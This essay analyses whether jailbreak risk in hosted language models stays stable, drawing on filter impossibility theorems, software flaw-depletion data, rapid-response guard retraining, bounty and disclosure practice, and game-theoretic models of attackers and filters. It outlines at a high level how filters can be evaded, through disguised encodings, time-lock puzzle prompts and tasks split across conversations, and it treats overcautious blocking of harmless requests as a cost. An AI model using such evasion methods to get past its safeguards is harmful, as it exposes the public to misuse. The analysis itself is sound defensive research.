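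A provider that monitors accounts can ban attackers for failed attempts. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps to create an adversarial example, with no risk of being banned. On a hosted model, even a small chance of a ban at each attempt would end most searches of that length, unless the attacker practised on a copy of the model or kept opening new accounts.

The most important difference may be that a provider can repair its defences after an attack, and the attacker then has to start again. A published defence stays as it is, so the attacker always has the last move. The record of image defences shows that most fixed defences fail once someone studies them properly, but it doesn't show how much harm attackers would do before a provider responds.

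Rando and colleagues accept that secrecy and complicated layers of safeguards have protected users from harmful content. They worry that both also keep outside researchers from testing the system properly, and that such limits have led to serious breaches in other areas of security. A provider that hides its classifiers slows down attackers, but also people who might report a weakness before an attacker finds it.

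### Why progress is hard to measure

The title of the paper by Rando and colleagues says that this field "Is Not Making Any Progress". Rando and colleagues argue that the problem of attacks on language models is harder to define, solve and evaluate than the same problem for image classifiers. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which is more optimistic about its own safeguards.

The success of a jailbreak is harder to judge than that of an image attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong answer. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies looked for particular phrases in the answer. Researchers now usually ask another language model to judge, but many of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to an attacker. Non-experts also struggle to judge, for instance,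 whether instructions for a bomb would work.

A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defence may get a near-perfect score while letting those answers through. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so tests must also measure how useful the model remains, which is difficult because there is no fixed list of tasks to check. Providers also change their systems without announcing it, so researchers often cannot repeat one another's tests.

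Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they think the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. This fits AISI's finding that experts took much longer to find universal jailbreaks but still found them in every system it tested.

Poor measurement weakens the optimists' evidence but does not show that risk is unstable. A published drop in attack success might reflect a lenient judge, and a published jailbreak might have produced only useless answers. Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work focus on narrow, precisely defined problems, where researchers can at least tell whether a defence is improving.

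### Whether better models automate the search

The evidence for the third claim is more mixed. Computers have long been better than people at finding adversarial images, because a program can follow the gradient towards a mistake. But Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that strong adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since a person had to work out how to attack each new defence.

Searching for prompts is harder to automate than searching for changes to an image. Text changes in whole tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust it by tiny amounts like a pixel, and it is unclear what the search should aim for. In 2025, Rando and colleagues described automated prompt searches as close to random and reported that people still found the best attacks. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and the experts who found universal jailbreaks for one of Anthropic's 2026 systems also used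 automated tools.

Automation helps defenders as well. It already supplies training examples for Anthropic's classifiers, and a developer can run an automated attacker against its own system before release. The third claim therefore holds only if better models help attackers more than they help defenders, which depends largely on what an automated attack costs.

### The price of tighter filters

The fourth claim is true at the extreme, since a filter that blocks everything stops every jailbreak. The trade-off can be severe well before that point. When Carlini and Wagner tested one type of detector on small colour pictures, it had to reject 40% of ordinary pictures to catch 70% of adversarial examples.

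Because dangerous requests are rare, even a small increase in the false-positive rate can affect many people. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others will block about 5,000 harmless requests. If catching nine more dangerous requests means blocking 1% of the harmless ones, the filter will block about 100,000 harmless requests. The developer would then block more than 10,000 additional harmless requests for each additional dangerous one.

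Blocking harmless answers can also make people less safe. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out that an overcautious filter may withhold a warning or remedy that someone needs.

But the trade-off can improve. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refuse far fewer ordinary requests than those in its 2025 trial and are still very hard to jailbreak. A developer can also tighten its filters for anonymous users and relax them for people whose identity and work it has checked. The fourth claim describes how far a developer can go with current filters, and better filters may raise that limit.

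### What the impossibility results prove

Several papers try to replace the historical argument with a mathematical proof. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has some particular behaviour, such as acting as a virus. A filter that has to judge programs by what they do will therefore sometimes fail. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they note that detecting malicious software is difficult in practice too.

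Their second result also covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can disguise an answer in any reversible way a user asks for, that the filter can't determine which disguises the user can undo, and that a disguised version of a forbidden answer is itself forbidden. For example, a model might be able to give only four answers, A, B, C and D, of which only D is forbidden. If a user asks the model to write A in place of D, then A becomes forbidden as well. The same could be true of B or C, and the filter can't detect which substitutions the user can undo, so it must block all four answers or none.

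Glukhov and colleagues say that this proof applies only to a filter that reads the answer alone, not to one that also reads the user's request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. A filter that reads both still faces the problem of judging programs. It may also miss an attacker who splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts and requests them in separate conversations, though the attacker has to know how the parts fit together, which a novice may not. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely more on access controls and monitoring of users, which is close to what the optimists recommend.

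Amer and colleagues give a more general version. They consider a model that could produce any text and a rule that forbids some of it. A filter can block exactly the forbidden texts if and only if an algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. If no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Infinitely many errors may still be a tiny share of the total. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only ten among the first billion whole numbers. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate and does not show that filters are ineffective. They suggest that a developer state how many errors it will tolerate, for which kinds of use and against which attackers. For AI agents, they favour monitoring what the agent does over judging its text, because a monitor that can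 see and stop every action can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines what a prompt filter with limited computing power can do. The paper assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model it protects, cannot see inside the model, and has to let ordinary prompts through. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles use cryptography to hide a message so that nobody can read it without first doing a set amount of computing.

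In the version that Ball and colleagues use, solving the puzzle means computing

r^(2^t) mod n

by squaring a number t times in a row, which more computers would not speed up. The person who made the puzzle knows the prime factors of n and can take a shortcut. If n is about 2,000 binary digits long and t is a billion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a billion. A filter that can't afford a billion steps cannot tell the puzzle from random data.

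Ball and colleagues use this to prove that, for at least one model, an attacker can quickly write harmful prompts that no fast filter can distinguish from innocent ones. Their proof constructs a model that solves the puzzles and follows the instructions inside, and they concede that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem does not show that such prompts exist for a model trained in the ordinary way, or that an attacker could find one quickly if they do.

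Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have caused real damage before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting one in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A follow-up, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), reports getting past prompt filters on deployed services, so the gap between a weak filter and a strong model is also a practical concern.

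Ball and colleagues have a similar theorem for output filters, which check the model's answers, and it covers even filters slower than the model. The theorem assumes that harm is hard to recognise from the answer, as with a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Where harm is easy to recognise, they say, an output filter is trivial to build. Detailed instructions for a chemical weapon are probably closer to the easy case, at least for a filter trained on expert examples.

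These theorems all concern safeguards outside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that outside filters miss valuable information about what happens inside the model, and Anthropic's probe already reads the model's activations. The theorems do not rule out defences that use this internal information, but such defences may still be insecure. Rando and colleagues note that similar methods once detected adversarial images and then failed against newer attacks.

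### From endless work to unpredictable risk

There is good support for the weak conclusion that a developer should expect to keep repairing a model as long as people keep attacking it. The developer cannot check every prompt, and cannot block everything without making the model useless. Defences that stay the same tend to fail once attackers adapt to them. The theorems also show that, for some rules, no perfect filter exists.

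An endless arms race is compatible with a steady level of risk. In the exposure model introduced earlier, the developer never finishes fixing jailbreaks, but if new ones keep arriving at the same rate and repairs take just as long, next year's risk will be the same as this year's. The claims about prompts, adaptation and filters imply only that new jailbreaks will keep arriving, not that the rate will change.

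Automation could increase the rate at which new jailbreaks appear. In the earlier example of two new jailbreaks a month and three-day repairs, at least one jailbreak was open 18% of the time. If the number of new jailbreaks grew by 10% a month and repairs still took three days, that share would rise to about 47% after a year. A developer who knew the trend could forecast this and speed up its repairs.

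The strong conclusion, that the arms race has no end, requires sudden changes that past data do not reveal. A new model might cause one, attackers and defenders might keep adapting to each other in cycles, or a new technique might defeat many safeguards at once. The last has already happened with image classifiers, where Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences that shared a weakness.

Suppose nine providers each have a 10% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, seven or more in the same year would happen about three times in a million years. If all nine share a single weakness, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding it each year, then all nine fail together about once a decade. The average is 0.9 failures a year in both cases, but in the second case, several years without a failure would be almost no evidence about the danger.

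Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, found that no single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied, so breaking them took separate work on each. Safeguards that each need a separate attack would produce a steadier stream of jailbreaks. Even with a shared weakness, the rate of jailbreaks might be constant on average over the long run if the chance of discovering the weakness stayed at 10% a year. But a developer would need decades of data to learn that, and few models stay in service for more than a few years.

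## Whether fixing known jailbreaks uses up the supply

The arms race could slow down by itself if the supply of jailbreaks is limited, because each one a developer fixes would leave one fewer for attackers to find. The rate of new jailbreaks in the exposure model would then fall over time. Software engineers have studied the same question about ordinary bugs for decades. They have some long records of real programs and a simple mathematical result that depends on strong assumptions.

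### A limit on what remains

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out how often a program can still fail after a long period of use and repair. Suppose it starts with N flaws. Users run into each flaw at its own constant rate, λ times an hour on average, and the developer removes the flaw the first time this happens. The chance that a flaw survives t hours is e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

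λe^(−λt) ≤ 1/(et)

because the left side is largest when λ = 1/t. Adding up all N flaws gives

expected rate of new failures ≤ N/(et)

where e is about 2.718. By time t, users have probably found the flaws that are easy to run into, and the very obscure ones hardly ever cause trouble. The flaws that matter most are those that take about t hours to find.

With 100 flaws and 1,000 hours of use, the limit is about 0.037 failures an hour, or one every 27 hours. After 10,000 hours, it is one every 272 hours. A developer can calculate this limit from the number of flaws, N, and the hours of use, without any record of past failures.

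For jailbreaks, the hours of use in the formula are hours of attack. If attackers put in the same effort every month, the limit on new jailbreaks per month falls steadily. For a pool of 100, it is 3.7 a month after ten months and 1.8 after twenty. If their effort doubles every six months, the limit levels off at about four a month, because the growing effort offsets the shrinking pool. A pool of 100 could supply four a month for only about two years, but the model may not stay in service longer than that.

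### Which assumptions hold for jailbreaks

The calculation assumes that the pool of flaws is finite, that every repair works and creates no new flaw, and that people keep using the program in the same way. None of these assumptions clearly holds for jailbreaks, and some are further from the truth than others.

Whether repairs slow the discovery of new jailbreaks depends mostly on how many flaws a model has. Two models might each yield one new jailbreak per ten hours of attack at release. If the first has 100 flaws, each of which takes 1,000 hours to find on average, then 1,000 hours of attack and repair will remove about 63 of them, and the rate of new jailbreaks will fall by nearly two-thirds. If the second has a million flaws, each of which takes 10 million hours to find on average, the same 1,000 hours will remove about 100 flaws, but the rate will hardly change. Bishop and Bloomfield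 describe the extreme case, in which a program has infinitely many infinitely small flaws and repairs never make any difference.

Software engineers can estimate N from the length of a program, but nobody has a comparable method for language models. Counting prompts would give far too large a number, because many prompts work for the same reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that one of them took part in research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A count like this could mean a large pool or a small one, depending on how much each repair blocks. For example, ten techniques can be used alone, in pairs or in threes in 175 ways. The developer needs ten repairs if each one defeats a technique wherever it appears, but may need 175 if each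 one blocks only a single combination.

The assumption that repairs work matters less than it seems. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if a flaw must cause d failures before the developer removes it, the limit becomes Nd/(et). A developer who needs to see each jailbreak five times would face up to five times as many successful attacks, but the limit would still fall as t grows. A faulty repair that introduces a new flaw also does little harm in the long run, since users will probably find that flaw too. This only holds if new flaws arrive slowly, and a developer who replaces the whole model may add many at once.

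The limit also holds only if people keep searching in the same way, and attackers have good reason to change how they search. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program with several modes of use. When users switch to a mode that nobody has tried, the hours spent on the other modes don't help, and the failure rate jumps. In the same way, a red team that spends 1,000 hours on single messages has not tested long conversations. The limit applies again once people have covered every mode, but attackers may keep inventing new ones. An adaptive attacker also looks for flaws the developer has failed to repair, so a surviving flaw can become easier to find over time.

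Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with data from several programs, including software for telephone switches. The switches often did better than the limit, sometimes by more than ten times, but failures became more frequent again when new switches went into service with different settings. For the telephone switches and two other programs, the researchers assumed that the true number of flaws was about 1.5 times the number already found. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the curve's shape than of whether anyone could have predicted it at release.

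In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield obtain a less pessimistic limit by assuming a log-normal spread in how hard the flaws are to find. The spread for jailbreaks is unknown, so it is hard to say whether this limit would apply to them.

### The record of ordinary software

Security flaws in software are a closer comparison to jailbreaks than ordinary bugs are, because people search for them on purpose. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs that the search was using up the supply. He used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of security flaws, to count the flaws reported in four programs in each quarter after their release. If the supply was shrinking, the counts should have fallen.

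| Program | Flaws reported | Change in the quarterly count, per quarter | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.11 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.21 |
| RedHat Linux 7.0 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.42 |

None of these trends is statistically significant. Rescorla also grouped flaws from many programs by the year in which they first appeared. Of the four years he examined, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

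They could not rule out a substantial decline either, since three of the four estimates in the table are negative and the uncertainty is large. Rescorla found a decline when he pooled all the flaws, but he warned that pooling exaggerates it, because a program released in 2000 cannot have a five-year-old flaw in data that end in 2003. He gives the time for half of the flaws to be found as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and his fitted curve implies 2.8. Depletion would be slow on any of these figures. The most severe flaws seemed to run out slightly more slowly than the rest.

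Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, suspected that the data was part of the problem. ICAT often fails to record when a flaw entered a program, so they examined the source code of the OpenBSD operating system and dated each flaw by hand. They found 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, of which 87 were already present at the start. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second.

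This decline is statistically significant. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven standard models of how reports slow down, and only one fitted acceptably. They used it to estimate that the rate fell from one old flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about 68% of the old flaws. That would leave roughly 40 undiscovered after seven and a half years.

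OpenBSD was a favourable case, because its developers had long made security a priority. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly for this reason, since a failure to find improvement there would have been bad news for other software developers. Their result was less encouraging than that of *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), which had estimated the decline from less data. Ozment later added a note that the decline starts later and is slower than he had thought.

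The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both are consistent with a supply of flaws that takes years to shrink by half, a decline that Rescorla's data were too noisy to detect. Neither study could measure how hard people were looking, and if researchers lose interest in an old operating system, reports will fall even though the flaws are still there.

Some evidence suggests that the number of flaws found depends heavily on the effort spent looking. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that work on OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, tripled after the discovery of a severe flaw called Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, developers had found and fixed 91 flaws. The count before Heartbleed was low mostly because few people had looked. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that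 the number of people fixing flaws in the Mozilla and Tomcat projects rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This might be because more people find more flaws, or because projects assign more people when there are more flaws to fix.

A longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* by Shi, Zou and colleagues, supports the view that old code improves. It covers 263 flaws in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines of code generally fell from one version to the next. Newly written code showed no such trend, and some versions added many flaws. The latest versions probably look better than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

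The evidence from software therefore gives some support to the idea that fixing flaws uses up the supply, at least while most of the program stays the same. At the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, 61% of OpenBSD's code had not changed since the beginning. A language model might stay in service for less time than reports of old OpenBSD flaws took to halve. But experts can find a jailbreak in hours or days, and far more people can try, so the supply of jailbreaks might also shrink much faster.

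### How much a single repair removes

Whether a developer can use up the supply of jailbreaks depends on whether each fix blocks one prompt or the whole technique behind it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this. It proposed that developers stop trying to build a defence that resists every jailbreak, and concentrate on noticing new jailbreaks and quickly blocking similar ones.

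The method starts with one or a few examples of a successful jailbreak. A language model then writes about 1,000 imitations, which use the same approach to request different kinds of harmful help. A small model called a guard reads each message before the main model does. The developer retrains the guard on the imitations and on ordinary harmless requests, so that it may learn the technique instead of the wording of one prompt.

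Peng and colleagues tried this on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, using six known types of attack. After the guard learned from one example of each type, new attacks of the same type succeeded 99.6% less often on average. They also altered each type of attack in a way the guard had not seen, to imitate an attacker who adjusts an old jailbreak after defenders block it. These variants succeeded 93.6% less often. The guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, though Peng and colleagues note that this may be partly because it had trained on requests from the same collection.

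They compared retraining the guard with four other ways of using the same imitations. In one, a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to match. Against familiar attacks, this worked nearly as well as retraining the guard, but it lost much more of its effect against unfamiliar variants. Generating more imitations helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them brought smaller gains overall.

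These results suggest that there may be far fewer distinct jailbreaks than prompts that work. But a persistent attacker could still succeed after a 93.6% reduction. If a variant used to work half the time, it would now work about 3% of the time, and 30 independent attempts would still have a 62% chance of producing at least one success. To prevent that, the developer would have to ban the attacker early enough or fix the variant too.

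The researchers also chose the unfamiliar variants in advance. A real attacker could keep changing an attack until it got past the new guard, so the experiment probably overstates how long a repair would last. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a jailbreak from the model's answer. They did not measure how long recognition would take, and this delay might be most of the exposure time if the attacker is careful.

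Developers now do something similar with deployed models, as Anthropic did when it repaired Fable 5. The laboratory result on unfamiliar variants is harder to check on these models, because developers see only the variants they detect.

### Retraining as attacks change

The rapid-response method relies on somebody noticing the first example. Piet and colleagues tested how well a detector could keep up without human help. They retrained it weekly, and after the first month it learned only from its own labels. It still did as well as a detector retrained on human labels for every earlier prompt.

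The detector would flag a slightly altered jailbreak and be retrained on it, which would prepare it for the next alteration. But if it classified a new technique as harmless, retraining on that label would reinforce the mistake.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that ignores what a prompt looks like. It replaces the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with other requests known to be harmful, then checks whether the model answers them. A prompt that gets the model to answer many different harmful requests is probably a universal jailbreak, even if nobody has seen anything like it. When both detectors were set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the second missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the one that retrained itself. But the second detector caught some novel attacks that the first missed.

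A detector that flags 1% of harmless prompts flags far too many for automatic blocking on a large service. Piet and colleagues suggest using the second detector to alert human analysts to possible new techniques. Together, the two detectors would cover frequent variants of known jailbreaks and occasional new techniques. However, they concentrated on jailbreaks that people write by hand and that work in a single message, and they assumed that attackers do not design jailbreaks to fool the detectors.

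New jailbreaks kept appearing throughout the ten months, and the detector needed continual retraining to catch them, so its low miss rate does not mean that the supply was running out. Retraining might let a developer keep the rate of misuse stable even if the supply is inexhaustible, as long as new jailbreaks remain similar to old ones.

### What a bounty programme buys

A bounty programme pays outsiders to find jailbreaks before attackers do. How much this helps depends on whether the two groups would find the same ones. If a model has 50 flaws that are equally hard to find, fixing 25 that outsiders report halves the rate at which attackers find new ones. If it has 10,000, fixing 25 lowers that rate by a quarter of a percent. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, and both groups will tend to find those first, so the reports probably help more than this calculation suggests.

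Rescorla used similar reasoning to question whether people should look for security flaws in software at all. In his model, publishing a flaw reduces the total damage only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, C_private is the damage while only a few attackers know about it, and C_public is the damage after everyone knows. Publication causes damage because many people take months to install a repair. If the supply of flaws is close to unlimited, p is close to zero, and publishing a flaw mostly helps attackers.

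Hosted models largely avoid this problem. The developer can repair the model for everyone at once without first disclosing the jailbreak, so C_public is close to zero. Rescorla noted that the calculation changes if developers can fix flaws without disclosing them. Privately reporting a jailbreak to the developer should therefore do at least some good, unless the repair blocks too many harmless requests. But if p is tiny, the money might be better spent on detecting jailbreaks when people use them.

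Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's bounty programme is one reason its known flaws per line of code started high and then fell quickly. They did not test this explanation, and Firefox also differs from OpenBSD in how often it releases new versions and how many people work on it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher has to be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement before submitting anything. The company then grades the report using criteria the researcher cannot see. The Anthropic campaigns described earlier offered rewards of up to $35,000, and Anthropic published the results.

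Anthropic's terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. It is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may tell other companies whose models it also works on. If not, the report might lead to a fix in one model while the jailbreak still works on the others.

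Anthropic has a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5. It does not pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the findings after agreeing a date with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

### The dispute over reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these arrangements leave many researchers with no safe way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, says he emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in October 2025, with evidence that the model would give clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and says that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the flaws.

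Their article argues for reform, and most of what it says about dealing with companies comes from their own experience. But the incentives they describe are plausible. A company that advertises how well its model resists jailbreaks has a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. It may also worry that a written record of the risk would help someone sue it later. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because the grading criteria and most of the reports are secret.

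Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers users to report them through buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method, rather than a single bad answer, and no assurance that anyone would act on the report.

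They also reject Google's premise, arguing that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues partly support this. A developer can probably block a reported technique quickly, but making the model resistant to unreported techniques is a much longer project. Even if Google is right about the longer project, it could still benefit from hearing about individual jailbreaks.

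The case for confidentiality is stronger. A jailbreak that becomes public before a repair is ready could help people do serious harm, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that researchers should keep it secret until then. But they object to indefinite secrecy, and would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay, while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Companies might reply that even a general description could help attackers find a variant, especially against unrepaired models.

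Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made its hacking programme more open because of pressure from the US government, which had cut off access to Fable 5 after a report of a jailbreak. They want every developer to run a similar programme for other kinds of misuse, and to accept reports all year instead of for a month or two at a time. Strict terms may already be keeping some people from taking part. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the confidentiality agreement, and one who was interested in the subject said signing it was a lot to ask.

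In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company. The CERT Coordination Center has played this role for software since 1988, and it also arranges how long a finding stays secret. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre. The tool can only work for jailbreaks if AI companies agree to respond.

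The organisation would publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take. Outsiders could then begin to estimate the arrival rate and exposure time that the case for stability depends on. They would also need to know how many hours people had spent searching, because a fall in reports could mean either that jailbreaks were running out or that researchers had stopped looking.

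## Whether two sides that adapt to each other reach a resting point

The exposure model assumes that new jailbreaks appear independently of what the provider blocks. In practice, attackers choose what to try partly based on what the provider has just blocked, and the provider chooses what to block based on recent attacks. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps determine whether this back-and-forth ever settles.

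### Two attacks and two filters

Suppose attackers know two attacks, A and B, and the provider has two filters, one tuned to each attack. It can run only one filter on any given request. The attacks succeed at these rates:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1% | 10% |
| Attack B | 20% | 2% |

Attackers want the jailbreak success rate to be as high as possible, and the provider wants it as low as possible. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

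If each side responds in turn to the other's last move, play cycles forever. When the provider runs filter A, attackers switch to attack B and succeed 20% of the time. The provider switches to filter B, which cuts this to 2%. Attackers return to attack A and succeed 10% of the time. The provider returns to filter A, which cuts this to 1%, and attackers switch to attack B again.

The average over the cycle depends on how quickly each side reacts. If all four stages last equally long, it is 8.25%. If the provider takes one day to respond and attackers take nine, it is about 2.9%. If the provider takes nine days and attackers take one, it is about 13.7%.

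The provider can make itself unpredictable by choosing a filter at random for each request. If it uses filter A for a share p of requests, attack A succeeds 10 − 9p percent of the time and attack B succeeds 2 + 18p percent. Attackers will use whichever attack succeeds more often, so the provider does best by making the two success rates equal. The rates are equal when p is 8/27, or about 30%, and each attack then succeeds about 7.3% of the time.

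Attackers can do the same by using attack A for two-thirds of their attempts, which gives them 7.3% against either filter. Neither side can do better by changing only its own mix, so this is an equilibrium, and 7.3% is the value of the game. A provider that always used filter B, the better of the two, would face 10%. A provider that reacts very quickly can get below 7.3%, but only while attackers are slow to respond.

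In 1928, John von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many strategies has such a value. His minimax theorem states that

max_x min_y xᵀMy = min_y max_x xᵀMy

where M is the table of success rates, x lists the probabilities with which attackers choose their attacks, and y does the same for the provider's filters. The left side is the success rate that attackers can guarantee even if the provider knows their mix. The right side is the rate that the provider can guarantee even if attackers know its mix. Because the two are equal, attackers gain nothing from learning how often the provider uses each filter, as long as they cannot tell which one will meet their next request.

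### Averages that settle while play does not

Attackers and providers don't usually calculate equilibria. They try things and do more of what works. Let q be the share of attempts that use attack A, and suppose that each side gradually shifts towards whichever option is currently doing better:

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(8 − 27p)

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(27q − 18)

The term 8 − 27p is attack A's current lead over attack B in percentage points, and 27q − 18 is filter A's current lead over filter B. As p and q change, the quantity

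(2/3) ln q + (1/3) ln(1 − q) + (8/27) ln p + (19/27) ln(1 − p)

stays constant. It is largest at the equilibrium, so players who start anywhere else can never get there. They go round it in a closed loop instead.

On one such loop, attacks succeed 3.5% of the time when 90% of attempts use attack A and 90% of requests meet filter A. Later on the same loop, 90% of requests again meet filter A, but only about 35% of attempts use attack A, and the success rate is 12.4%. The average success rate over the whole loop is exactly the value of the game, 7.3%.

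Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that under a broad family of learning rules, play in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every strategy keeps returning close to where it started, even though its average over time converges. This result applies to players who adjust continuously, and players who learn in larger steps can behave differently.

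If jailbreaking worked like this, a bad month followed by a good one would not be evidence of a trend. The average success rate would be steady over a long enough period, but a single test could land anywhere on the loop.

### What one new attack does

Suppose someone discovers attack C, which succeeds 15% of the time against either filter. The value of the game jumps from 7.3% to 15%, because attackers can now get 15% by always using C. Attack C succeeds less often than attack B does against the wrong filter, but it raises the value because the provider can't reduce its success rate by switching between the existing filters. Even with years of data averaging 7.3%, the provider would have had no warning of the jump.

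The provider could then build filter C, which cuts attack C's success rate to 1.5% but lets attacks A and B through at their higher rates of 10% and 20%. With three attacks and three filters, the value is about 9.7%, which is much better than 15% but still worse than before attack C appeared.

A new attack can raise the value or leave it unchanged, and a new filter can lower it or leave it unchanged. The theorem therefore guarantees a stable average only while the set of strategies is fixed. If both sides keep inventing attacks and filters, the effects might offset each other and keep the average steady, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

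The set of possible attacks is fixed from the start, because a model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length and so there are finitely many, and the full game has a value. But neither side knows most of its own strategies, so the success rates seen so far depend on the ones people have discovered. The value of the full game could be much higher than today's average success rate, or much lower if providers have more left to discover than attackers do.

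### Where the real contest is not zero-sum

In the example, the provider could run only one filter per request. Running both would hold the success rate of attack A to at most 1% and that of attack B to at most 2%, which would nearly end the contest. The provider might still choose not to run both, because doing so would block every harmless request that either filter blocks.

Suppose that a service receives 1,000 attack attempts and 10 million harmless requests a month. Each filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, and the two filters never block the same ones. Compared with the equilibrium, running both filters would prevent at least 53 successful misuses a month and block 5,000 more harmless requests. This would be worthwhile if the provider considered one misuse at least as bad as blocking about 94 harmless requests. The decision is easy if the misuse involves biological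 weapons but much harder if it involves rude jokes.

A false positive hurts the provider and its user without helping the attacker, so the contest is not really zero-sum. John Nash proved that such games still have an equilibrium if each side has finitely many strategies. But there may be several equilibria, with different success rates, and players who learn by trial and error may not reach any of them.

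*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* proposes scoring attackers on both success and how hard they are to detect, and defenders on both blocking attacks and not refusing harmless requests. It also borrows from wargame research a measure of competitive pressure that compares what each side achieves in the contest with what it could achieve against a cooperative opponent. This would give separate estimates of how much safeguards hinder attackers and how much attackers harm ordinary users. The paper reports no experiments on language models, and treats it as an open question whether the process converges when many groups of attackers adapt at once.

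Attackers also differ in their aims and means. Suppose that 90% of them lack the skill for attack B and can only use attack A. The provider should then run filter A all the time. The overall success rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

and nobody has a reason to change, so the cycling stops. But the skilled attackers succeed one time in five for as long as this lasts. If they are also the ones who do the most damage, a low and perfectly steady average would be misleading.

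### Bacteria and viruses

Biologists have studied a similar contest between bacteria and a virus that infects them. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues observed the two evolving together in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011). At first, the bacteria became resistant to more types of virus, and the viruses became able to infect more types of bacteria. Over time this escalation slowed, and fluctuations in which types did well became more important.

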